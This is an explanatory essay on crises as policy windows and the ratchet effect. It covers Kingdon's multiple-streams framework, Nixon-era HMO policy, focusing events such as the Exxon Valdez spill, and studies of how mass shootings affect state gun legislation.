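# Crises as policy windows and the ratchet effect of emergency measures

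## What policy windows and ratchet effects are

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of reaching a government's agenda or becoming law. Crises often open such windows. The ratchet effect is the pattern in which government activity or power expands during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to its earlier level. Together, the two ideas suggest that new laws, taxes and agencies tend to arrive in bursts, many of them during wars, disasters and economic slumps, and that some from each burst remain after the crisis ends.

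The idea of a policy window comes from political science research on agenda-setting, or how officials come to take some problems seriously and neglect others. John Kingdon set out the standard version in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), where a window is a chance to join a problem, a proposal and favourable politics. The ratchet effect comes from economic history. Peacock and Wiseman found in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that British public spending had risen in steps around the world wars, and Robert Higgs based a history of twentieth-century American government on a similar pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987).

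### The terms

*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes policy windows as often fleeting. Kingdon warned that people who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). A window opened after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and the US Congress broke a long deadlock to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Windows can also open without a disaster. Republicans cut taxes in 2017 because an election had given them the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

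A focusing event, such as the Exxon Valdez spill, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Most disaster researchers use the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full. An event may also count if it only reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm has to fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable place or community. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw.

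The definition of a focusing event is narrower than the everyday meaning of "crisis". DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the definition because experts had expected something like it, it built up over weeks, and it struck everywhere. The pandemic still had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed. So a crisis can open a policy window without being a focusing event, and slow crises may well work differently from sudden ones.

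An emergency measure is a law, power, tax, agency or programme that a government adopts in response to a crisis and justifies by it. Britain's first income tax is an example. According to UK Parliament, the prime minister, William Pitt, introduced it in 1799 to help pay for war with revolutionary France, after increases in other taxes were hardly enough. The rate was 10 per cent on yearly incomes over £200.

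The ratchet effect is named after the toothed wheel that turns one way and resists turning back. Higgs writes in *Government Growth* that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended, but not all of it, so each episode left government permanently larger. British government spending is the classic example. Peacock and Wiseman plotted it from 1890 to 1955, when it rose from 9 to 37 per cent of gross national product, and found that it peaked during war or preparation for war, with a plateau after each peak. They called the shift from one plateau to a higher one the displacement effect.

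Spending after a crisis counts as "higher" only if it exceeds what it would have been without the crisis, because governments also grow in quiet times. Suppose a state spends 100 a year and its spending normally grows by 2 per cent annually. A war drives spending up to 200, and five years after the war began it has fallen to 130. Without the war it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet is about 20, not 30. If spending later returns to the old growth path, there was no lasting ratchet. Historians can't observe what spending would have been without the war, so they have to estimate it, and much of the argument about ratchets is about that estimate.

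Persistence is how long a measure remains in force and in use after the crisis that produced it. New York City's rent controls, which Higgs traces to the Second World War, are an example of long persistence. A power that is still law but that nobody exercises, or an inspectorate with no money for inspectors, does not meet this definition because it is no longer in use.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, legislators usually include one because they want the chance to judge a law on its merits again after a fixed period. Under Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, as Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* explains, most provisions were to expire after two years, ministers could extend that period by six months or shorten it, and Parliament had to review the Act's operation every six months. A sunset clause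 means that supporters of a measure must find the votes to keep it, rather than opponents having to find the votes to repeal it.

### Opening and lasting

People who say that crises change policy usually mean both that a crisis makes possible a change that was blocked before and that the change lasts. Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The history of the British income tax shows that a policy window and a ratchet effect can occur separately. War made Pitt's tax of 1799 possible, but UK Parliament's *Key dates* lists its abolition "by popular demand" in 1816, a year after the end of the Napoleonic War. Robert Peel, then prime minister, brought the tax back in peacetime in 1842, at seven pence in the pound, or about 3 per cent, on incomes over £150, so that he could remove import and export duties on more than 700 items. Peel meant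 it to be temporary, but government commitments kept growing, the Crimean War of 1853–56 pushed them up further, and, as UK Parliament notes, the tax "has remained ever since". The permanent tax therefore began without an emergency, though a later war helped to keep it in place. Pitt's tax may have made Peel's task easier by leaving behind a method and a memory that an income tax was possible, even though the law itself had lapsed.

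People conflate the two claims partly because some scholars have combined them into a single concept. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* describes a common picture of how institutions develop, in which long stable periods are occasionally interrupted by brief phases when larger change is possible. Scholars call these phases critical junctures and, when they use the term, stress the lasting impact of the choices made in them. The concept is reasonable for studying turning points after the fact, but it is a poor guide for anyone in the middle of a crisis, because historians will rarely count a phase as a juncture if it looked open but had no lasting effect.

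The two founding literatures also measured different things. Kingdon studied how a subject gets onto the agenda. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, counts that narrow focus among the framework's limitations, since it left unexplained why many subjects that reach the agenda never become law, and later scholars had to extend the theory to cover adoption. Nor did Kingdon's theory cover what happens to a law ten years on. Peacock and Wiseman studied total government spending, which can stay high even as most of the measures that first raised it disappear. Rationing ends and the ministries that ran it close, but tax rates stay up and the money goes to pensions and hospitals. A ratchet in the size of government therefore gives the sponsor of an emergency law little indication of whether that law will survive. Peacock and Wiseman themselves wrote that they did not think social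 disturbances raise spending permanently in every case.

### Four questions about any crisis

We can ask four separate questions about a crisis such as an oil spill, a war or the AI agent incidents of 2026: does it get attention, does a government adopt anything in response, does what it adopts address the problem, and is the measure still in force and in use years later? The answer can be yes to some of these and no to others.

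Suppose a road bridge collapses at rush hour, killing 31 people and dominating the news for three weeks. Investigators take fourteen months to find that water had seeped into the steel cables and rusted them from the inside. But in the seventh week, the legislature passes a Bridge Safety Act, which requires a yearly visual inspection of every bridge and creates an inspectorate to do the work. Visual inspections can't detect rust inside a cable. Twelve years later, the cables are still rusting, but the inspections continue, the inspectorate has 200 staff, and the firms it hires lobby for its budget.

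The state across the river has bridges of the same design. Its legislature waits for the investigators' report, then requires tests of the inside of every cable, with a five-year sunset clause because the tests are expensive. The tests work, no bridge falls, and the subject drops out of the news. When the five years are up, nobody proposes a renewal, so the law lapses even though it was right. In a third state, the collapse leads to a month of hearings at which one party blames underfunding and the other blames the contractors, and no bill passes. In a fourth, an engineer in the highways department had read some worrying maintenance reports and changed the cable standard years before the collapse, with no public attention.

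The first two states score equally on a count of new laws, but the first scores higher on a count of laws still in force after twelve years, even though its law is the useless one. A law can last without being good, so a campaigner who wants a lasting law has good reason to worry about which law it will be.

Mass shootings in the United States get attention but seldom produce national legislation. According to the Maricopa textbook, support for stricter gun laws can jump by as much as 20 per cent after a shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, far less time than a bill usually needs. DeLeo and colleagues give a second reason in their pandemic study. More attention to a bitterly contested issue brings in advocates on every side, who each try to crowd out other accounts of the problem with their own. Attention does not always open a window. Signé reports Birkland's finding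 that the result depends on the policy area and on whether organised groups are ready to take up the issue.

Whether a new law addresses the problem is the hardest of the four to settle. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster does not show that anyone has learned from it, because many such laws only send more money to existing institutions and programmes without any review of whether those had worked. The answer often has to wait for an inquiry, as in the invented bridge case. It also depends on how one defines the problem. One citizen may see a law that expands police powers after a terrorist attack as a remedy while another sees it as a new problem, and waiting will not settle that disagreement.

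Persistence can also be misleading, although it looks easier to measure because one can check whether a law is still on the books. Sunset clauses set an expiry date, but Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, found that those in British and Australian anti-terrorism laws had rarely led to the end of the measures concerned. Blackbourn argues from the parliamentary debates that legislators included them for accountability, so that laws made in haste would be reviewed. On that reading, a clause can work even when the measure survives. A measure can also stay because removing it is inconvenient. The Health Foundation notes that some provisions of the Coronavirus Act, including one on clinical negligence, were to remain in place, reportedly because the recovery still required them and repeal would take new primary legislation.

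### Why the timing of policy matters

If governments set most policy in short periods, people who want lasting change may achieve more by drafting a proposal and finding allies before such a period than by putting the same effort into pressing for change in the long stretches between these periods.

Invented numbers can illustrate the case for preparing for a crisis. Suppose that a proposal has a 1 per cent chance of passing in an ordinary year, and that one year in ten brings a window, in which an unprepared proposal has a 10 per cent chance and a well-prepared one 30 per cent. A group has the resources for only one of two plans. It can campaign through the nine ordinary years and double the yearly chance to 2 per cent, which raises the chance of success over those years from about 9 to about 17 per cent, a gain of 8 points. Or it can prepare for the window and gain 20 points. Preparing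 is much the better plan if laws passed either way last equally well. But if laws passed in a crisis survived less than two-fifths as often as laws passed in calm, the advantage would disappear. The case for preparing therefore needs fairly good estimates of both how much a window improves a prepared proposal's chances and how well laws passed in a crisis last.

It also rests on the premise that short periods matter most, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) is sympathetic to Higgs's theory but acknowledges several rival explanations of why governments grow. Higgs also gives weight to slow causes such as industrialisation, the growth of cities and the widening of the vote, and holds that trends and crises shape one another. The spending figures he reproduces can support either emphasis. Between 1913 and 1920, British government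 spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 per cent of national output, while in Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War, it rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent, as a theory of crises would predict. But between 1960 and 1980, the Swedish share rose from 31 to 60 per cent with no world war or Great Depression to account for it.

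## How the multiple-streams framework explains policy windows

Kingdon's idea of a policy window comes from his multiple-streams framework. He started from research on how universities make decisions and developed the framework from interviews about American health and transport policy in the 1970s. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, puts the number of people interviewed at more than 240.

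### The garbage can model

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", organisations whose members have no consistent goals, do not fully understand how the organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. Universities were the main example, but Cohen, March and Olsen thought that almost any organisation is like this part of the time.

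In an organised anarchy, people rarely start from a problem, list the options and choose the best. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive separately. At a meeting to appoint a dean, for example, one professor might bring up a complaint about salaries and another a plan for a new institute, and the outcome depends partly on who turned up. Kingdon's paraphrase, reproduced in University of Utah course notes, describes participants "carrying their pet problems and solutions with them". A solution can therefore come before the problem it is supposed to solve. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, whose promoters look for a use for it, such as managing the payroll.

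They turned these ideas into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems, which ran for twenty periods. In each period, every participant and every problem moves to whichever choice available to it is closest to completion. The group completes a choice once it has spent enough energy to deal with all the problems attached to that choice. Participants together supply 5.5 units of energy per period, or 110 in total, of which 60 per cent, or 66 units, is effective. In the most demanding version, each problem needs 3.3 units, so the twenty problems need exactly 66.

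The group could in principle solve every problem, but in most versions of the model it usually made decisions without solving any. Sometimes it completed a choice before any problem had become attached to it. At other times the problems moved to another choice, which made the original decision easy because it no longer had to solve anything. These results show that an organisation can be busy, make decisions on time and still leave most of its problems unsolved. But they follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence about any real university, let alone a government.

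Kingdon took from the model the idea that a problem and its solution can exist side by side for years without anyone connecting them. Signé notes that Kingdon also merged the participants and the occasions for decision into a single politics stream, reducing the four streams to three.

### Problems, policies and politics

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. They may put up with traffic jams or a disease for decades before that happens. Kingdon named three things that can change their minds. Indicators are figures that officials watch, such as death rates or the cost of a programme. Focusing events, such as an oil spill, draw sudden attention to a harm. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes through complaints, audits and overspending.

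None of these settles what the problem is. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, point out that politicians in a liberal welfare state may welcome the pressures of globalisation while politicians in Scandinavia see the same pressures as a threat. Framing also matters in AI policy. Signé reports that Schiff (2024) compared social media with the agenda of the US Congress and found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention to it. The effect appeared when people discussed the economic side of AI but not its ethics, even though lawmakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics.

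The policy stream consists of proposals and the specialists who work on them, such as civil servants, academics, legislative staff and analysts for interest groups. Specialists float ideas, criticise them and combine them with others. Kingdon compared the process to natural selection and called it a "policy primeval soup". A proposal is more likely to survive if it would work in practice, fits the specialists' values and is something the government could afford. It also helps if the specialists expect the public and elected politicians to accept it. A tax that economists admire may fail because nobody can collect it, as may a cheap, practical measure that specialists find unjust.

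This selection can take years, while attention to a problem may last only weeks. So the framework implies that a proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. The economist Milton Friedman held the same view about ideas and crises.

The politics stream covers the public mood, the strength of organised interests and changes of government. Specialists mostly try to persuade one another, whereas politicians bargain, so a well-argued proposal may still have no votes. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg explain in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that parties matter more in parliamentary systems than in the United States, where Kingdon worked. In parliamentary systems, parties outweigh the public mood and interest groups, and their own experts help to write proposals. In an autocracy, specialists favour ideas they think the leader will approve.

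### How windows open

A policy window gives people a chance to couple the three streams. This is usually done by a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in a proposal and looks for a problem to attach it to. Signé describes research by Johannesson and Qvist (2020) on how entrepreneurs also shape a decision in advance. They may keep opponents out of the discussion, direct attention away from the controversial parts, or propose a large reform in small steps, so that politicians commit to several steps before the whole reform is visible.

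Windows open in either the problem stream or the politics stream, and which one it is affects whether officials look for remedies or problems. After a train crash, officials want a remedy, so anyone with a finished rail-safety proposal has an advantage. After an election, a new government already has remedies it likes and looks for problems that would justify them. A sponsor of the same rail-safety proposal would do well to stress safety after a crash and the new government's promises after an election.

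Bolukbasi and Yıldırım describe windows in the problem stream as unpredictable and those in the politics stream as partly predictable, because elections come at regular intervals. This rule is reasonable but has exceptions. A prime minister can resign without warning, and a statistics office may announce a year ahead when it will publish figures on hospital waiting times. Annual budgets and the expiry dates of laws also give people time to prepare. A sunset clause therefore schedules a window that both supporters and opponents of the law can use.

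### Why windows close

The Commons Library's summary of Kingdon lists several reasons why a window closes. People may believe they have fixed the problem, whether or not they have, or decide that the effort is going nowhere. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. The window may also close without a law because no single proposal gets enough support, even though almost everyone agrees that something has to be done.

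Attention also fades for reasons largely unrelated to whether anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs described this in a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", as an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the first stage, experts know about a bad condition but the public does not, and the condition is often worse then than it will be later. In the second, a dramatic event brings public alarm and confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged and others bored, and a new issue usually takes over the headlines. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though more than in the first, and the agencies and programmes created when concern was highest often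 continue.

Downs thought concern about pollution would fade more slowly than concern about most issues, because people could see and smell pollution and could blame it on a small number of companies. If the stages do come in Downs's order, a legislature has the most support for acting during the second stage, when few people have yet worked out the costs. If it waits for better information, it may find that the public has moved on.

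### Health maintenance organisations under Nixon

One of Kingdon's cases is the rise of health maintenance organisations (HMOs) in the United States. An HMO charges its members a fixed fee in advance for their medical care, so it doesn't earn more by treating them more.

The problem was that medical prices and federal spending on Medicare and Medicaid were rising fast by 1970. Congress had created these two public insurance programmes in 1965 for older and poorer people. Officials could see the rising costs in general indicators and in feedback from the programmes.

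The proposal existed before the problem. Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, had sold prepaid care to the public since 1945. Paul Ellwood, a Minneapolis physician, named such plans "health maintenance organisations" and argued that the government should encourage them because a fixed fee gives doctors a reason to keep people healthy. The idea did well on each of Kingdon's tests. Existing plans showed that it could work, and the federal government would not have to pay for a new insurance system. The emphasis on competition between private organisations suited Republicans, and many liberals had favoured prepaid group practice for years.

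The Nixon administration, which took office in 1969, had a political motive to act. Democrats in Congress were calling for national health insurance, and the administration needed a health policy of its own to offer instead. Ellwood met senior health officials in Washington in February 1970, and within weeks the department had taken up the idea. Nixon recommended HMOs to Congress a year later.

Ellwood was the policy entrepreneur. He coupled the streams by presenting prepaid care, an old form of medical practice, as the answer to the new problem of rising costs when the government wanted an answer. The outcome would probably have been different if any of these parts had been missing. Prepaid care might have stayed a matter for specialists if costs had not risen, and officials might have chosen something else or waited if Ellwood had not been involved. These are guesses, and one case is not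 enough to test them.

Sledge (2023), in *Policy Escalation*, gives a different account of how health insurance, a wider subject than HMOs, came to matter to Nixon. In what Sledge calls policy escalation, officials working on one issue find that they also need a policy on a related one. Nixon's officials were trying to reform welfare so that it rewarded work. A family that earned slightly too much could lose all its Medicaid cover at once, which undermined that aim, so welfare reform raised the question of health insurance. On this account, the health problem did not arise independently of the administration's other plans. The two explanations can both be partly right, but Sledge's gives a smaller role to chance and to outside entrepreneurs.

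### From the agenda to a law

Ellwood's meeting took place in February 1970, and Congress passed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973. Kingdon's theory covers the beginning of that period much better than the end. Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer therefore proposed in 2015 that coupling happens twice, first in an agenda window to produce a proposal and then in a decision window to turn it into law.

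Different people carry out the second coupling. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg call them political entrepreneurs, meaning ministers, members of parliament and others in leading positions, who may have had no part in developing the idea. Once a policy entrepreneur convinces them, they look for a majority. They need the consent of every veto player, or a way around those who refuse. They can weaken the measure to win a hesitant party (a concession), add something that party wants (a package deal), or manipulate how others see the choice.

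Such bargaining produced the HMO Act. It provided $375 million over five years and required many employers that offered health insurance to include a qualified HMO among the options if one was available. But to qualify, an HMO had to provide a broad set of benefits, accept new members regardless of their health during certain periods, and charge sick and healthy people similar premiums, none of which was required of ordinary insurers. These conditions made qualified HMOs expensive, and Congress loosened them in 1976. A law can therefore differ from the proposal that reached the agenda in ways that determine whether it works.

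Signé describes a revision by Øvald (2024), who found that an agenda window tends to produce a commitment to act rather than a finished proposal. If that is usual, policymakers still have to settle much of the content in the second stage, as well as win the votes. A minister who promises "a new law on bridges" after a collapse has committed the government to very little of the law's content, so a campaigner who stops lobbying after the promise may miss the stage when that content is decided.

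Scholars have since extended the framework to later stages of a policy. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note that bargaining leaves many laws ambiguous, so officials still have choices to make in carrying them out. They also note that the framework needs little adaptation to explain how policies end. Ending a policy is also a policy change, so by the framework's logic a repeal needs a problem, a proposal and enough votes at the same moment, and an existing law will often survive because nobody brings the three together.

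### Testing the framework

In 2023, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer stated the main idea as a general hypothesis that a change to the agenda becomes more likely when a window is open, the streams are ready to be joined together, and a policy entrepreneur is pushing for the change. They also wrote separate hypotheses for the individual streams and for later stages of the policy process.

Two reviews together found 645 articles in English, published between 2000 and 2022, that applied the framework empirically. Most applications are case studies. For the later years, DeLeo and colleagues began with 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon or the main handbook chapters, and kept the 334, fewer than one in ten, whose abstracts said they applied the framework. These articles covered 66 countries, but just over half dealt with health or governance, and 73 combined the framework with other theories.

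The many case studies support the framework less than they seem to, because researchers tend to choose cases in which policy changed. Suppose a researcher studies twenty safety laws and finds that a serious accident came less than a year before each. If serious accidents happen every few months, the same would be true of any law, including one unrelated to accidents. A researcher who identifies windows by the passage of laws will also never find a window in which no law passed. A better test defines the window beforehand, say as the six months after any accident that kills more than ten people, and compares what legislatures do inside and outside such periods. Statistical studies of focusing events come closer to this because they start from the events rather than the laws.

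The framework's language makes the difficulty worse. "Stream", "window" and "primeval soup" are metaphors, and researchers can apply them to the same events in different ways. In a 2016 review quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, Jones and others complained that analysts use the same vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts". Critics have asked whether the framework can be wrong at all or is only a convenient way to tell a story. If a proposal fails, an analyst can always say afterwards that the streams were not ready.

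Some scholars also doubt that the streams are independent. Cohen and colleagues conceded that the streams in their own model were not completely independent, but treated them as independent to build it. Signé cites a stronger challenge from Khanal and others (2025), who argue that large technology companies act in all three streams at once. These companies draw attention to some AI issues and away from others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. If one company can influence the problem, the proposal and the politics together, chance explains less of how the three come together.

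Defenders of the framework have answered some of this criticism. Evidence could count against the 2023 hypothesis, although a single failed reform does not refute it because it concerns only likelihood. Researchers can test it only if they judge the streams' readiness before they know the outcome. In 2022, Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Zahariadis collected agreed ways of measuring the main concepts. Signé reports that Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) had already proposed measuring windows by size and duration, and entrepreneurs by persistence, access to power and skill at building coalitions.

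Scholars have also begun to test the framework quantitatively. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite DeLeo and Duarte (2022), who studied whether indicators influence the agenda, and Goyal (2022), who studied the spread of an energy code for buildings in India. Both studies test individual parts of the framework. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg helped to develop the framework, so they are not neutral judges, but they accept that scholars can still use it carelessly and write that such scholars "cannot claim that they cannot do better".

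The replies address the problem of loose language better than the problem of case selection. Clear definitions let researchers compare cases, but researchers still lack cases in which a window opened, an entrepreneur had a good proposal ready and nothing happened. For now, the framework is useful for checking whether a reform has what it needs, but not for predicting how likely it is to pass.

### Punctuated equilibrium

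The framework is also better at explaining why policy changes than why it usually stays the same. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their punctuated equilibrium theory starts from the premise that governments cannot attend to every subject at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of officials, legislators and interested organisations. Such a group has a policy monopoly if it controls both how people understand the issue and who can take part in decisions about it.

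For years, American farm officials and chemical companies could treat pesticides mainly as a way to produce more food. Once others succeeded in presenting them as a danger to health and wildlife, new committees, agencies and courts got involved, and policy changed faster. Opponents of a policy monopoly can speed this up by taking the issue to a more receptive body, which Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping.

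Unlike the multiple-streams framework, the theory makes a statistical prediction about many decisions together. If attention to a subject is usually low and occasionally intense, most policy changes should be tiny and a few enormous, with fewer moderate ones than a normal curve would give. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found this pattern in US federal budgets. This pattern fits the idea that policy moves in bursts, but it does not show that crises cause those bursts, since an election or a slow shift in opinion could also break up a monopoly.

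Kingdon's framework is more useful for following one proposal and the people behind it, and punctuated equilibrium for judging how much resistance it will meet. The two can lead to different expectations about the same crisis. A problem, a proposal and a willing government may all be present after a disaster, but if the policy monopoly holds, the officials and companies that ran the field before will write the response.

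## What measured crises have done to legislation

Studies that start from crises, rather than from the laws that followed, suggest that a crisis often makes legislatures busier, but that the direction of any new laws depends largely on who holds power and which groups have organised.

### Disasters and the congressional agenda

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He looked at how much attention each subject received after an event and whether this depended on the number of deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people who might reasonably have been at risk.

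The size of the event mattered, and so did organised groups. Scientists and engineers who studied earthquakes formed a small professional community that could use each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and when Congress discussed them it talked mainly about relief for victims. Neither subject produced much open conflict, because no one lobbies on behalf of a natural hazard.

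Industrial accidents are different because a company may be to blame and has money to lose. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) reports that after the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general, without linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez. Pictures of oiled birds in the Alaskan wilderness helped the groups that wanted to bring more people into the dispute, so the companies had good reason to keep the discussion low-key. By contrast, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which did no visible damage, the nuclear industry came forward and argued that its safety systems had worked.

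In the same paper, Birkland revised his earlier theory that an event brings the causes of a problem into focus and so narrows the debate to a few explanations. He calls that view incomplete at best, because a large event can widen the debate instead. After the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, people blamed lax parents, violent music and video games, easy access to guns, and a lack of money for violence prevention programmes. Congress could do little about several of these, since the constitution limits its control over entertainment and local governments run most schools. It increased penalties for school shooters and funding for school security.

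The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a fairly simple immediate cause. The hijackers carried weapons past airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but the attacks also gave specialists a chance to raise many other aviation issues, most of them already familiar to them, from bomb detection to checks on airport workers. Birkland suspects that greater clarity can make a law harder to pass, because compromise needs some ambiguity and a clear threat makes defenders of existing policy resist harder.

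### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Birkland's comparison shows how attention shifts after a disaster, but it can't fully separate the effect of the disaster from everything else happening in Congress at the time. The fifty American states offer a better test because they make most of the country's gun laws, and mass shootings happen in some states and not others at unpredictable times.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, studied shootings between 1989 and 2014. They counted incidents in which the shooter killed at least four people, at least three of them neither relatives nor partners, and excluded killings connected with gangs, drugs or other crime. They also collected all the gun bills they could find in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, a total of 20,409, of which 3,199 became law.

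Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change in states that did not. Suppose legislators in each of two states introduce 16 gun bills in an ordinary year. The year after a shooting in the first state, its legislators introduce 20 bills, while those in the second state introduce 18. The first state's total rose by 4, but the second's rose by 2 without a shooting, so the method attributes only the other 2 to the shooting. This is right only if, without the shooting, both totals would have changed by the same amount.

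The actual model applies this reasoning to every state and year at once. It sets the expected number of bills at exp(*a* + *b* × *shooting*), where *shooting* is 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 otherwise. *a* covers everything else in the model, including the state's usual level of activity and its trend, national changes in that year, the party in control and unemployment. Luca and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.143. Since exp(0.143) is about 1.15, a shooting raised the number of bills by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 bills in the average state. The standard error is 0.069, so the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere between about 1 and 32 per cent.

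Several checks support the result. Luca and colleagues assigned invented shootings to states at random and found no effect, as expected if the method worked. Leaving out any single state made little difference. Of 32 economic, social and political variables, only unemployment predicted where shootings would happen, and the researchers controlled for it.

The response was also far out of proportion to the number of deaths. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in the period, but Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though they warn that this figure is imprecise. Attention is a likely reason, since each hour of gun-related evening news after a shooting was associated with a 13 per cent increase in bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage,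 so the study doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the coverage itself.

Most bills fail, and a count of bills does not show whether gun laws are becoming stricter or looser. Luca and colleagues therefore paid eight people to read summaries of the 3,199 laws without knowing what the study was about. Each law was judged independently by two of them, who decided whether it tightened gun control, loosened it, did both, did neither or was too unclear to classify.

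Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun control rose by 115 per cent in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant change in such laws under Democratic legislatures, and no significant effect on laws tightening gun control under either party.

The doubling adds a fraction of a law per shooting, because the average state passed a law that both readers classed as loosening about once every four years. Under Democratic legislatures, the estimated effect on stricter laws was close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer such laws to a third more, so they don't show that shootings had no effect. Shootings that killed at least ten people led to a significant increase in stricter laws under both parties, although that result rests on only eleven cases in which a state had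 such a shooting in a given year.

One reason Republicans might loosen gun laws after a shooting is that many of them believe armed citizens can stop an attacker. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. Organisation probably mattered too. Supporters of gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters and give money, and gun-control organisations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. More attention to guns therefore helped gun-rights supporters, who were better prepared to use it, even when the event seemed to favour their opponents.

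The study's findings on whether laws tightened or loosened gun control rest on only 37 per cent of the laws, because the two readers disagreed about 48 per cent and some others were neutral or unclear. This would matter less if the omitted laws resembled the rest, and a comparison of 100 disputed laws with 100 agreed ones found a similar share of minor measures in both groups. The remaining classifications are fairly reliable. When both readers agreed on a law's direction, the researchers' judgement matched theirs more than 90 per cent of the time.

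The method also can't detect a national response. If the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut led legislators in all fifty states to introduce five more bills each, the model would treat the increase as part of a busy year and attribute none of it to the shooting. The total effect could therefore be larger than 15 per cent, and its direction could differ from that of the effect within the state, especially for the shootings that received the most attention.

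The balance between the two sides has also changed since 2014. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* describes the growth of a better-funded gun-control movement after Sandy Hook, including Everytown for Gun Safety, which spent more than $15 million on state races in 2020. That year, states passed 42 laws tightening gun control and 14 loosening it. These totals don't show what any shooting caused, but they suggest that the earlier pattern was not fixed. Within weeks of the 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year, it allowed classroom teachers to carry guns.

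### More bills, unchanged votes

A shooting could also change policy by changing individual legislators' minds. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, looked for this effect in the votes of 14,585 state legislators between 2011 and 2022. They gave each legislator a yearly score based on votes on more than 15,000 bills, which the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, had classified as strengthening gun control, weakening it or doing neither. The scores come from comparing legislators in pairs, so a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that one legislator supports stricter laws than the other.

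Chen and Kappelman then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one. Across 53 shootings, the average change in score was 0.024, which is close to zero relative to the standard deviation of 0.732 among legislators. The data rule out average shifts larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The result was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for school shootings, for shootings with nine or more deaths, and for legislators whose districts lay within 100 miles of a shooting.

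Sandy Hook is weaker evidence than it seems that shootings move legislators towards gun control. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for the area, helped to pass a strict gun law in 2013, and his score moved a long way towards gun control between 2011 and 2013. But Chen and Kappelman found that shifts of this size were just as common among legislators with no shooting in their district. McKinney's shift also probably began before the shooting, which took place on 14 December 2012, because most of it already appears in his score for that year.

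The two studies are compatible because introducing a bill is much easier than changing a legislator's vote. A single legislator can usually introduce a bill, and the majority party largely controls which bills reach a vote. Suppose that 60 members of a legislature want looser gun laws and 40 want stricter ones. In an ordinary year, the leaders bring one loosening bill to a vote, and it passes by 60 to 40. After a shooting, members introduce more bills of both kinds, and the leaders bring two loosening bills to a vote. Both pass by 60 to 40, so the number of loosening laws doubles even though nobody has changed their mind.

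Legislators may also have strong reasons not to change their votes. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had represented districts where shootings took place. One, a Republican, said party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in extra spending to defend the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this. Five interviews in the state with the widest party divide on guns cannot show how common such pressure is, but they suggest why a legislator might feel strongly about a shooting and still vote as before.

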